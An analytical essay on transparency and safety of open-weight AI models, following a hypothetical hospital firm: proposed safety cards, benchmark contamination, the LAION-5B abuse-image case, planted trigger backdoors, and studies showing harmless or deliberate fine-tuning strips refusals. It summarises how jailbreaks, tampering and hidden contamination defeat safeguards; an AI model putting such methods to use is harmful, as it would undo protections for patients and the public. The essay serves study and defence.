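Outside evaluators fill only part of the gap. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web, and CAISI ran its own tests of the same model. But according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the US government's voluntary safety review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. In any case, the hospital firm would learn little about how a model handles drug doses from tests of hacking and dangerous biology.

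### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card for open-weight models, to go with a standard use policy and a rewritten licence. They want developers to describe what they observed in tests instead of stating principles such as fairness. Developers would also list on the card which other models influenced theirs and explain how they trained it to behave safely.

To document misuse risks, the developer records how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a paraphrase, a fictional framing, a conversation that escalates over several turns, and a jailbreak (a trick that gets round refusals). Chae and colleagues give "Refuses 95% of direct requests" as an example entry. The developer also states the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers. This record would give the hospital firm many of the test conditions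 it cannot work out for itself.

The card also has a medical section, where the developer ticks whether the model avoids diagnosing without a disclaimer, avoids giving treatment instructions, refers users to professionals and corrects medical misinformation. Another box shows whether the developer tested the model for medical harm. Similar boxes cover suicide and self-harm, including whether the model suggests emergency resources.

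Near the end of the card, the developer lists known failures and things it has not tested. It can tick one box to disclose that nobody has systematically checked safety in other languages. If that box were ticked, the firm would know to test its Polish and Vietnamese drafts with particular care. In the final parts, the developer states that the card applies only to the release it describes. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again, at least with spot checks, and update or replace the card.

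This would be clearly better than a vague warning, but the firm would still have questions. Chae and colleagues make numerical benchmarks optional because they consider a model's origins more important. For a firm that drafts replies to patients, the benchmarks probably matter more. A tick beside "refers users to medical professionals" doesn't show whether the model does so in 99% of cases or in 60%. The card also has no place to list results by language. A developer could add these figures in the free-text fields, but one who wanted to do the minimum could leave them out.

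The old card may also stay attached to a modified model. If the hospital firm published its fine-tuned version with the developer's card unchanged, the next company would read test results for a different model. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed cards and machine-readable records that follow a model through each modification. These would help people see which version a result belongs to, but somebody would still have to test the new version.

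### Tests that require the weights

Supporters of open models can object that customers of closed services also depend on what the developer tells them, and can check less of it. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 industry letter argue that open weights let many outside researchers examine a model's behaviour and find its weaknesses.

Having the weights does help the hospital firm. It can keep the exact version it tested, and try it on real patients' messages without sending them to another company. It can see how the model behaves without a filter, in case a filter fails. It can also look inside the model, for example with Microsoft's backdoor scanner, or train a copy on bad examples to see how easily that undoes the safety training. Casper and colleagues note that such tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

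The firm can answer most of its questions without access to the model's weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, distinguishes prompting a model from fine-tuning it or examining its internals. Researchers can prompt both open and closed models, but most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights. To find dangerous drafts or weak Polish, the firm only has to send messages and read the replies. A company using a closed model could do the same if it had permission to send the messages.

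The objection is therefore right that open weights allow more testing, but specialists would run most of the extra tests. An eight-person firm benefits mainly when a university, a security company or a government institute runs them and publishes the results. However, Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

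### Cost and selective reporting

Having developers do more of the general testing makes economic sense. If a thousand firms each spend ten hours discovering that a model confuses two units of measurement, they spend 10,000 hours on something the developer could have found and reported once. But the developer cannot test the effects of a firm's own fine-tuning before the firm has done it.

In 2011, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, impose costs on companies, often fail to inform anyone, and can displace more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers.

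That is true of a bank's security team, but a firm with eight employees may have nobody who understands every field. The proposed card has nine parts and dozens of boxes, and a busy reader may skip most of them. Chae and colleagues accept that too many items can overwhelm people and say they tried to allow for this. The hospital firm would probably benefit more from a one-page list of failures and a set of test messages it could run straight away.

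Developers also have an interest in looking good. One that tested ten languages could publish the six best results without writing anything false. A developer that honestly reports a failure may even look worse than a rival that never looked for one. Chae and colleagues acknowledge selective disclosure and suggest outside audits, checks by hosting platforms and community-run benchmarks. They also expect selective reporting to be harder when the model card, use policy and licence have to agree, but that requirement would not reveal the four missing languages.

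An outside reviewer can notice what a developer left out. When METR reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing gpt-oss, 7 of its 17 recommendations were for better ways to draw out what the model could do, and 6 were for additional evaluations and benchmarks. OpenAI had already planned unusually thorough tests for an open-weight developer, so the records of less careful companies probably have larger gaps.

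When third parties test a model independently, its developer doesn't choose what to publish. iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own tests, which Gray Swan wants to change with its tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia. That partnership might raise doubts about its independence, but Gray Swan published the poor result for Nvidia's model.

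A public tracker is most useful for narrowing the choice to two or three models before a firm asks clinicians to evaluate them. It cannot cover every hospital's needs, and developers can train their models to do well on its tests.

### How to find out whether better records reduce harm

Better records would presumably prevent some accidents, but no one knows how many. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question. They suggest following models over several years to see whether those with fuller documentation are misused less, and running controlled experiments on how downstream developers behave.

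A study comparing harm rates between models with more and less careful model cards would be hard to interpret. A developer that writes a careful card probably also trains its models carefully, so a lower rate of harm might have little to do with the card. Misuse is also a poor measure of whether documentation works, because better documentation would not stop a fraudster. Records should make the most difference to firms that want to avoid harm but don't know where to look.

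An experiment with such firms would be more convincing. Researchers could give sixty small firms the same model, the same old patient messages and the same budget, and ask each to build a drafting tool. Twenty firms, chosen at random, would get an ordinary model card. Another twenty would get a full record of known failures and test conditions, and the last twenty would get that record plus ready-to-run test messages. Clinicians who did not know which firm had built which tool would then count the dangerous drafts.

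If the full record made no difference on its own, the firms either did not read it or could not use it. If only the firms with ready-made tests did better, developers should focus on sharing tests and keep the cards short. The researchers would also need to count firms that dropped a language or decided not to offer the product, because a good record may prevent harm mainly by leading firms not to deploy a model.

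The experiment would still measure dangerous drafts, not injured patients. A dangerous draft harms nobody if the nurse corrects it, but nurses may check less carefully as the drafts improve. Hospitals could supply the missing figures by logging which model version wrote each draft, what the nurse changed before sending it, and which errors reached a patient.

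## What cannot be managed without knowing the training data

The hospital would learn from logs of this kind how often the drafting tool makes mistakes, but seldom why. The cause may lie in the training data, which developers of open-weight models usually don't release. The eight-person firm that built the tool can learn some of what it needs by testing the finished model, though how much it can learn depends on the question.

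### Whether a test was in the training set

Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 880 of the 1,000 questions on a public medical test. The questions and answers are on the web, so the developer may have accidentally included them in the training data, a problem known as contamination. If the model had memorised 400 of the answers, it got only 480 of the other 600 questions right, and that score of 80% is a better guide than 88% to how it will handle new questions. Anyone with the training data could search it for the test questions, remove any matches from the test and recalculate the score.

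Without the training data, researchers have to look in the model for traces of the test questions. A model tends to predict text better if it was trained on it, so many detection methods measure how predictable the questions are. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that one method can work on a set as small as a typical benchmark, provided the tester also has similar questions that the model has certainly never seen. But many benchmarks have separate parts for training and testing, and only training on the test part spoils the score. None of the methods could reliably show which part a developer had used.

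Newer ways of training make contamination harder to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that older methods do little better than guessing when contamination happens during reinforcement learning, and introduced a method that does better. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten methods on contaminated models and found that further training on clean examples could remove evidence that was detectable at first. A developer could hide contamination this way, deliberately or by accident.

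The firm can largely avoid this problem by building a test from the hospital's messages. Those messages have never been on the web, so the test is clean as long as the firm keeps the test messages out of its own 5,000 training examples. But this does not make the public scores that the firm used to choose a model any more reliable.

### Where a bias came from

The tool might tell men with chest pain to call an ambulance, but more often tell women with the same symptoms to book an appointment. The firm can measure the difference by sending 200 messages twice, changing only the patient's sex the second time. The result is enough to decide whether the product is safe to offer.

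The firm needs to know the cause to choose the right repair. The training data may contain few descriptions of heart attacks in women, or many old ones that mistake them for anxiety. The developer may have trained the model to sound reassuring, or the nurses' replies may have the same tone. The firm can check its own contribution by giving the original model the same messages. If the bias was already there, the firm cannot trace the cause any further. It can still add examples of women having heart attacks and test again, which may work even if nobody finds the cause.

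Knowing the training data would also help the firm decide what to test. A clinician happened to notice the difference between men and women, but nobody may think to check how the model handles patients who describe pain in Vietnamese idioms. If the firm knew that the model was trained on hardly any Vietnamese medical text, it would test this first. Knowing Machines, a project that investigated a large image dataset, considers the training set the strongest influence on what a model can do, and observes that few people have examined a training set.

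A gap in the data is only a clue to what caused the bias. To confirm the cause, somebody would have to fill the gap, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that research on how data shapes behaviour may also need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The firm could not do this work, though a university might.

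### Personal and copyrighted material

A model's output can reveal some of its training data. If a model reproduces a page of a novel word for word, the page was almost certainly in the data. But the novel may have been in the data even if the model does not reproduce it, because models memorise only part of what they train on.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why subtler signs do not amount to proof. A novelist who accuses a developer of training a model on her book has to show that the detection method would rarely flag a model that had never trained on it. Measuring how often that happens would take copies of the same model trained without the book, which the novelist cannot make.

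Zhang and colleagues accept three better kinds of evidence: extracting the text from the model, finding a watermark in the text, and planting a "canary". To plant a canary, a publisher could write 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random and put only that one on its website. If a model later assigns the published sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999, the odds of this happening by chance are 1 in 1,000. The method helps only those who planted something before the developer collected the data.

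The hospital firm has its own reasons to care what is in the training data. Chae and colleagues warn that people with rights over the data may still make claims even when a developer has released the weights under a permissive licence. According to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), thinks a model may itself fall under data protection law if someone could extract personal data from it or use it to single a person out. If the firm tried a few hundred prompts and saw no names, that would be weak evidence that nobody could do either.

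Asking the developer what is in the training data may not help, because the developer may not know. The ICO spent two years examining ten developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Stability AI. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, it found that many did not understand well enough whether their training data contained personal data.

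### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2023, outsiders found illegal material in the training set LAION-5B because the set was public. The German nonprofit LAION compiled it with the help of Common Crawl, as a list of more than 5.8 billion image links, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5.

That September, a researcher who had looked at keywords in a public dataset warned David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that it might contain child sexual abuse images, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel's team first narrowed the list with LAION's own classifiers for sexual content, according to Notebookcheck. It then relied mainly on tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduce an image to a fingerprint and compare it with those of known abuse images. The researchers did not look at the images. They reported matches to the National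 Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed them where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them (404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023)). The true number was probably higher, because the team had checked only part of the dataset (SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023)) and fingerprints can match only images already catalogued. Even so, the suspected images made up less than one in a million of the whole dataset.

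Testing the image generators could not have shown that they had trained on real abuse images. Fortune (2023) reports that anti-abuse researchers had thought these tools produced abuse images only by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. A generator trained on real abuse images could produce much the same output. The cause matters because keeping children's pictures apart from pornography does not remove photographs of actual abuse. LAION had said that it used rigorous filters against illegal content, and outsiders could check that claim only because the dataset was public.

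LAION took the dataset offline and later republished it with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. Removing the links did not change models already trained on the images, and people already had their own copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, called for the withdrawal of models based on version 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. He reported that version 1.5 was still the most popular model for making explicit images because users disliked the later, more heavily filtered versions.

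Open data did harm here as well as good, because anyone with the public list could use it to find the images. The Observatory adds that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts it. A developer with a private dataset could run the same fingerprint check and delete the matches before training, without exposing the victims again, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

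### Behaviour planted behind a trigger

Recent research, including work described by Help Net Security, shows that people can cheaply plant backdoors in open-weight models that ordinary use would be very unlikely to reveal. Testing is a poor defence because there are too many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Microsoft's scanner can narrow the search, though not for every kind of backdoor.

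Training data would help in some cases. If a stranger had planted poisoned pages on the web for developers to collect, an investigator might find the same odd phrase beside the same instruction on hundreds of pages. But the data would not help if someone had altered the weights after training, and a dishonest developer could leave the poisoned pages out of the published data. An outsider would have to repeat the training to check whether the published data produced the published weights. Until somebody does that, the firm has to rely on limiting what the model can access.

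### Models trained on other models

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a strong model's answers. A developer may also use one model to grade another's answers during training. Either way, the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes, opinions and refusal habits.

Chae and colleagues call the result a "hidden heritage problem", because developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard form. If the hospital firm's model refuses to discuss overdoses, the firm cannot tell whether the developer chose that behaviour or it came from another company's older model. If researchers find a fault in that older model, the firm has no way of knowing that its own product may share it.

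Hidden ancestry can also weaken a safety check. Suppose the firm has a second model, from a different company, review every draft before the nurse sees it. If both developers trained on answers from the same older model, both models may get the same children's dose wrong, and the reviewer will then approve the mistake. The firm can test for this by giving both models the same 500 questions and counting how often they make the same error. Many identical errors would suggest a common ancestor without proving it, because unrelated models also get some of the same hard questions wrong. The count is enough to show the firm how much the second model adds, but it doesn't identify the ancestor, so the firm cannot look up that model's known faults.

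Some developers have a reason not to disclose their training data. Developers of closed models try to stop others from training on their models' outputs, and a company that had trained on them anyway would be unlikely to say so.

### What the Transparency Index found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the newest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for its flagship model at the time. Seven companies disclosed which other models theirs were derived from. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

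Training data was among the weakest areas. The table shows what share of the data indicators each of the five companies with an open-weight flagship model met.

| Developer and model | How it acquired the data | What the data contains and who can examine it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
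| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

The last column covers five indicators: the size of the data, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider can access it directly, and whether the description is detailed enough for others to replicate it. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored only on size. Size is probably the least useful of the five to the hospital firm, which would rather know how much of the text was in Vietnamese.

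The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the fall because the criteria had changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

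Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that secrecy about data is largely a company's choice. IBM shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. But IBM sells to businesses that ask for such records, and it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. A company that spends far more to compete at the frontier may have more to lose from disclosure.

AI2 publishes OLMo's training data, training code and checkpoints along with its weights. A researcher can search the data for test questions, count the Vietnamese documents, look for a particular person's name, or change the data and train the model again. The hospital firm could do the simpler searches itself, but it would probably give up some performance by choosing OLMo, because most of the strongest open models come without their data.

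### Why developers withhold the data

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits are one reason developers are reluctant to reveal what they trained on. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Rights holders could use a list of sources to identify whom to sue, so they have as much reason to want one as developers have to withhold it.

Competition is another reason developers withhold information about their training data. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4 in 2023, including how it had built the dataset, it cited competition and safety (Silicon Republic's *Leading AI models are lacking in transparency, report claims*). Developers work hard to choose and clean their data, and a rival that could see the result might copy it with little effort.

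Publishing a dataset can also hurt people who had no part in making it. Copies of someone's old address or medical history would spread and could not be withdrawn. Instructions for making a pathogen would be easier to find in a single dataset than scattered over the web. Even a detailed list of what a developer filtered out for safety could guide someone who wanted to put it back.

Privacy and safety are strong reasons not to publish the raw training data, but they give a developer little reason to refuse to describe it. For example, disclosing that 0.2% of the text was Vietnamese would not harm patients whose records are in the data. The only substantial reasons to withhold a description are copyright and competition, and both mainly protect the developer.

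### Summaries, search tools and auditors

Developers could partly disclose their training data by publishing a summary, letting people search the data without downloading it, or showing all of it to an auditor who must keep it confidential.

| Question about the training data | Summary | Search tool | Auditor with full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a given test? | Rarely | Yes, if the wording is close | Yes |
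| Which languages or subjects are scarce? | Yes, if it gives proportions | Roughly | Yes |
| Does it contain a given book or person? | Only if it names the source | Usually | Usually |
| Does it contain known abuse images? | No | No | Yes |
| Did somebody plant a trigger in it? | No | Only if the searcher can guess the phrase | Sometimes |
| Which models wrote parts of it? | Yes, if it names them | Rarely | Yes, if the developer kept records |

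California has required a summary of training data since January 2026, and EU law requires one too. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 items California requires, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law does not define how much detail is enough. A developer could truthfully report that it used synthetic data without naming the model that generated it. It could also report that it had cleaned its data, as LAION could have done before Thiel's team examined its dataset.

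Developers often describe their training data vaguely. The ICO criticised statements that training data "may incidentally include personal data", according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). Researchers who built a Mozilla-supported framework for assessing training data summaries write in Tech Policy Press that open source developers lead in transparency, while big developers are skirting a disclosure mandate.

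A search tool would work well for narrower questions. The firm could submit the 1,000 medical test questions and learn how many appeared in the data, and a novelist could submit a few distinctive sentences. Searches for exact wording would miss paraphrases, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies how contamination can go undetected when the training data contains a translation of the test. The tool would also need limits, or people would use it to look up strangers' telephone numbers. Returning counts instead of passages would help.

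An auditor could do nearly everything that an outsider can do with open data, except let everyone else repeat the work. The LAION-5B investigation suggests that an audit need not expose the data, because Thiel's team counted matches without looking at the pictures. The hospital firm would then depend on the auditor's honesty, skill and choice of questions, and on the developer showing the auditor the real training data.

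Researchers could compare these arrangements by planting faults in small models trained with OLMo's public data and code. They might add 200 test questions to the training data, remove most of the Vietnamese medical text, add an invented person's address, hide a trigger, and include another model's answers to medical questions. Some models would have no planted faults. Separate teams would then look for problems using the weights alone, the weights and a summary, a search tool, an auditor's help, or all the data. The researchers would count the faults each team found, its false alarms on the clean models, and the hours it spent.

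If the teams with a search tool found almost as many contaminated tests as the teams with all the data, there would be little reason to demand full publication just to find contaminated tests. If only auditors and the teams with full data found the trigger, a summary would not be enough for a model that handles payments or medical records. The trial would cover only honest disclosure, because the organisers would write accurate summaries. Auditors would have to compare several developers' published summaries with the underlying datasets to learn how accurate summaries are in practice.

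## Whether the original developer's safeguards survive modification

Choosing the training data is also one of the few ways a developer can protect a model against changes other people make later. Most other safeguards are easier to lose, and how easily depends largely on where the developer put them.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Suppose a developer does not want its model to help anyone grow a dangerous virus. It can remove papers on how to do this from the training data so that the model never learns the technique, train the model to refuse questions about it, or run the model behind software that blocks such questions and answers.

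Gaps in a model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse requests are in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them. Blocking software is a separate program that a developer can publish with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can easily disable it. Even when a developer builds labelling of AI-generated output into the weights, fine-tuning can remove it, according to Tse and colleagues.

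The hospital firm and the fraudster therefore start with a model that has the same refusals and gaps in knowledge. The fraudster would remove the refusals on purpose, but the firm may also lose some of them by accident.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a company can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that got the worst grade.

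| Model | Harmless dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The models had gone through the data only once. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training on purely helpful examples may make it less likely to refuse. Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

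Later studies found the same effect in newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama 3.2 and Mistral models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then sent them 440 unsafe requests. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data complied with 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another, a difference of about 40 requests. They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the datasets' questions, and it became much less harmful than when trained on other people's answers, so the content of the data probably does more damage than the act of training.

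*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model's refusal rate on harmful requests could fall to between 60.5% and 65.5% after training on harmless general instructions, with a similar pattern for medical questions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some from Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family. Harmless fine-tuning still made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, with little loss of ability. But the paper reports the most harmful result from many training settings, so its scores show how bad the result could be for a firm with no harmful intent, not how bad it usually is. The tests of harmless fine-tuning also covered only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models of late 2026.

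Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards only slightly. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on medical, legal and financial data. The models that had safety training before this complied with more harmful requests afterward. The average increase was 3.3 percentage points, or about seven more requests out of 200. The largest was 10.3 points, for Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned on medical data.

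The hospital firm should probably not expect such a small loss. Paramkusham's medical data consisted of exam questions and short questions about research papers. The firm's 5,000 examples are full replies to people who asked for help, which makes them more like Alpaca and Dolly.

Results are mixed for models that other organisations have fine-tuned for medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general-purpose counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Medical fine-tuning evidently doesn't have to make a model less safe, but someone has to take care to preserve its safety.

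### What this means for a well-meaning firm

The hospital firm could easily miss the loss of safeguards. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning could bring back harmful output in image generators while picture quality stayed the same or improved. Similarly, nurses might like the firm's new drafts because they sound more like a nurse, while the model has become more willing to tell a patient how to misuse a drug. The firm will find out only if it compares its version with the original model on risky messages.

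It has to run this comparison on the exact version it will ship. If it retrains the model on the same 5,000 messages, the new version may be better or worse by chance, so the old result no longer applies. It should also repeat the test a few times, because Fraser and colleagues got different scores even from the same model.

Somebody should also read a sample of the replies. Paramkusham used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but". An early version did not recognise curly apostrophes, so one Llama model appeared to comply with harmful requests several times more often than it did. A firm that made this mistake might spend weeks trying to fix a problem its model didn't have.

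Further training can change a model's accuracy as well as its refusals. On a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Gemma 2 lost 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on medical or financial data, while Llama 3.2 gained about two points after training on legal or financial data. For a tool that drafts replies to patients, a loss of accuracy may be worse than failing to refuse a few requests.

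If the firm finds that the safeguards are damaged, it can try to repair them, but no method is dependable yet. Qi and colleagues added 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the share of replies given the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 examples did no better, and the model remained far less safe than the original. When Paramkusham mixed safety examples into the training data, the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 9.6 points on average. The results may conflict because the two studies used different safety examples, but a firm cannot assume that adding such examples will help.

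*SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage. It is meant for the developer who did the fine-tuning, who is best placed to do both, according to the paper. The library's licence allows free use for research and audits but not for commercial exploitation, so the developer might have to pay for a commercial licence to repair its product. It is also unclear whether a repair would survive further fine-tuning.

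The firm could avoid some of this work if it could tell in advance which models would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards lasted better when the developer's safety training data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data. But the firm can use this finding as a clue only if developers let it see their safety data, and most do not publish their training data.

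Saad Hossain, who led the *TamperBench* study, wants models for public services such as healthcare to be assessed and procured more rigorously, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The hospital could refuse to buy the drafting tool until the firm shows it safety results for the fine-tuned version, since the original developer's results would not be enough.

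### Deliberate removal

In tests by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, modified open models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

Researchers have designed training methods meant to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models and found that none withstood a full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They scored replies from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests. After malicious modification, an ordinary Llama 3 model scored 0.85 on average. One defence, TAR, lowered this to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. A version of Llama 3 that TAR's designers had published scored only 0.18 on a test of general ability, against about 0.45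 for the ordinary model, so a company would have little reason to use the published version.

Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to modify as smaller models in the same families.

Some of these defences may still be useful against accidents. One defence, CRL, made almost no difference against malicious modification, but after harmless fine-tuning, a Llama 3 model with CRL had a harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. When the researchers weakened their attack and tuned another defence, Booster, to resist it, a Qwen3 model's harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. A weak attack is closer to what happens when a firm overlooks a few bad examples in its data. Developers could therefore have good reason to use a defence that would not stop a determined attacker, provided it does not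 make the model much worse at its work.

### Removing knowledge before training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge mostly in place, so a modified model might reveal information that the original was trained to withhold, such as the fatal dose of a poison. It could not reveal the dose if it had never learned it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. The researchers, mainly from EleutherAI and AISI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach skills relevant to biological weapons.

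The researchers used another model to draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the number of documents removed at that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

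O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with harmless questions, on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the standard version of the test by always choosing the longest of four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the options were never shown together. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

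The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

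O'Brien and colleagues also tested harmless fine-tuning by training the models further on Wikipedia text and repeating the biology questions. The filtered models did no better than before. Circuit breaking, a rival defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. A firm that fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo its refusals, but is unlikely to teach it virology.

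Ten thousand steps is still not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They think the main obstacle might be getting good training data. The dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

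The experiment also doesn't show whether filtering would work as well in a leading model. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, and the researchers stopped training them before they could compete with other models of their size. OpenAI's filtering of biology data for gpt-oss, a much stronger model, had little apparent effect. Casper and colleagues think the success of filtering may depend on details such as how much data a developer removes, which developers often leave out of their model cards.

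### When the user supplies the missing information

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if a person pastes it into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models each paper's abstract before they answered. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence worked once the researchers combined further training with the supplied text.

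O'Brien and colleagues argue that in such cases the model may add little danger, because a person who can find the right paper could simply read it. This argument is good for experts but weaker for novices, who might find a paper and not understand it. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that a novice could easily answer from the abstract. It shows that filtered models can understand an abstract, but not that they could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and suspect that the same may be true of models. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this in large models.

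Filtering also seems to work poorly for attitudes. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not a general willingness to be rude or help with a crime. In The Irish Times' article, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago also worried that a model without dangerous knowledge might be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for harm.

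Teaching the model false facts did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then trained models on the result. These models often did better on the dangerous questions than models trained without any such documents, perhaps because even wrong biology made them more familiar with the subject.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

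A developer can remove much of the specialised literature on dangerous viruses from the training data and still have a model that writes good code, summarises contracts and drafts letters to patients. The model would be less useful to biologists, but most customers would not notice.

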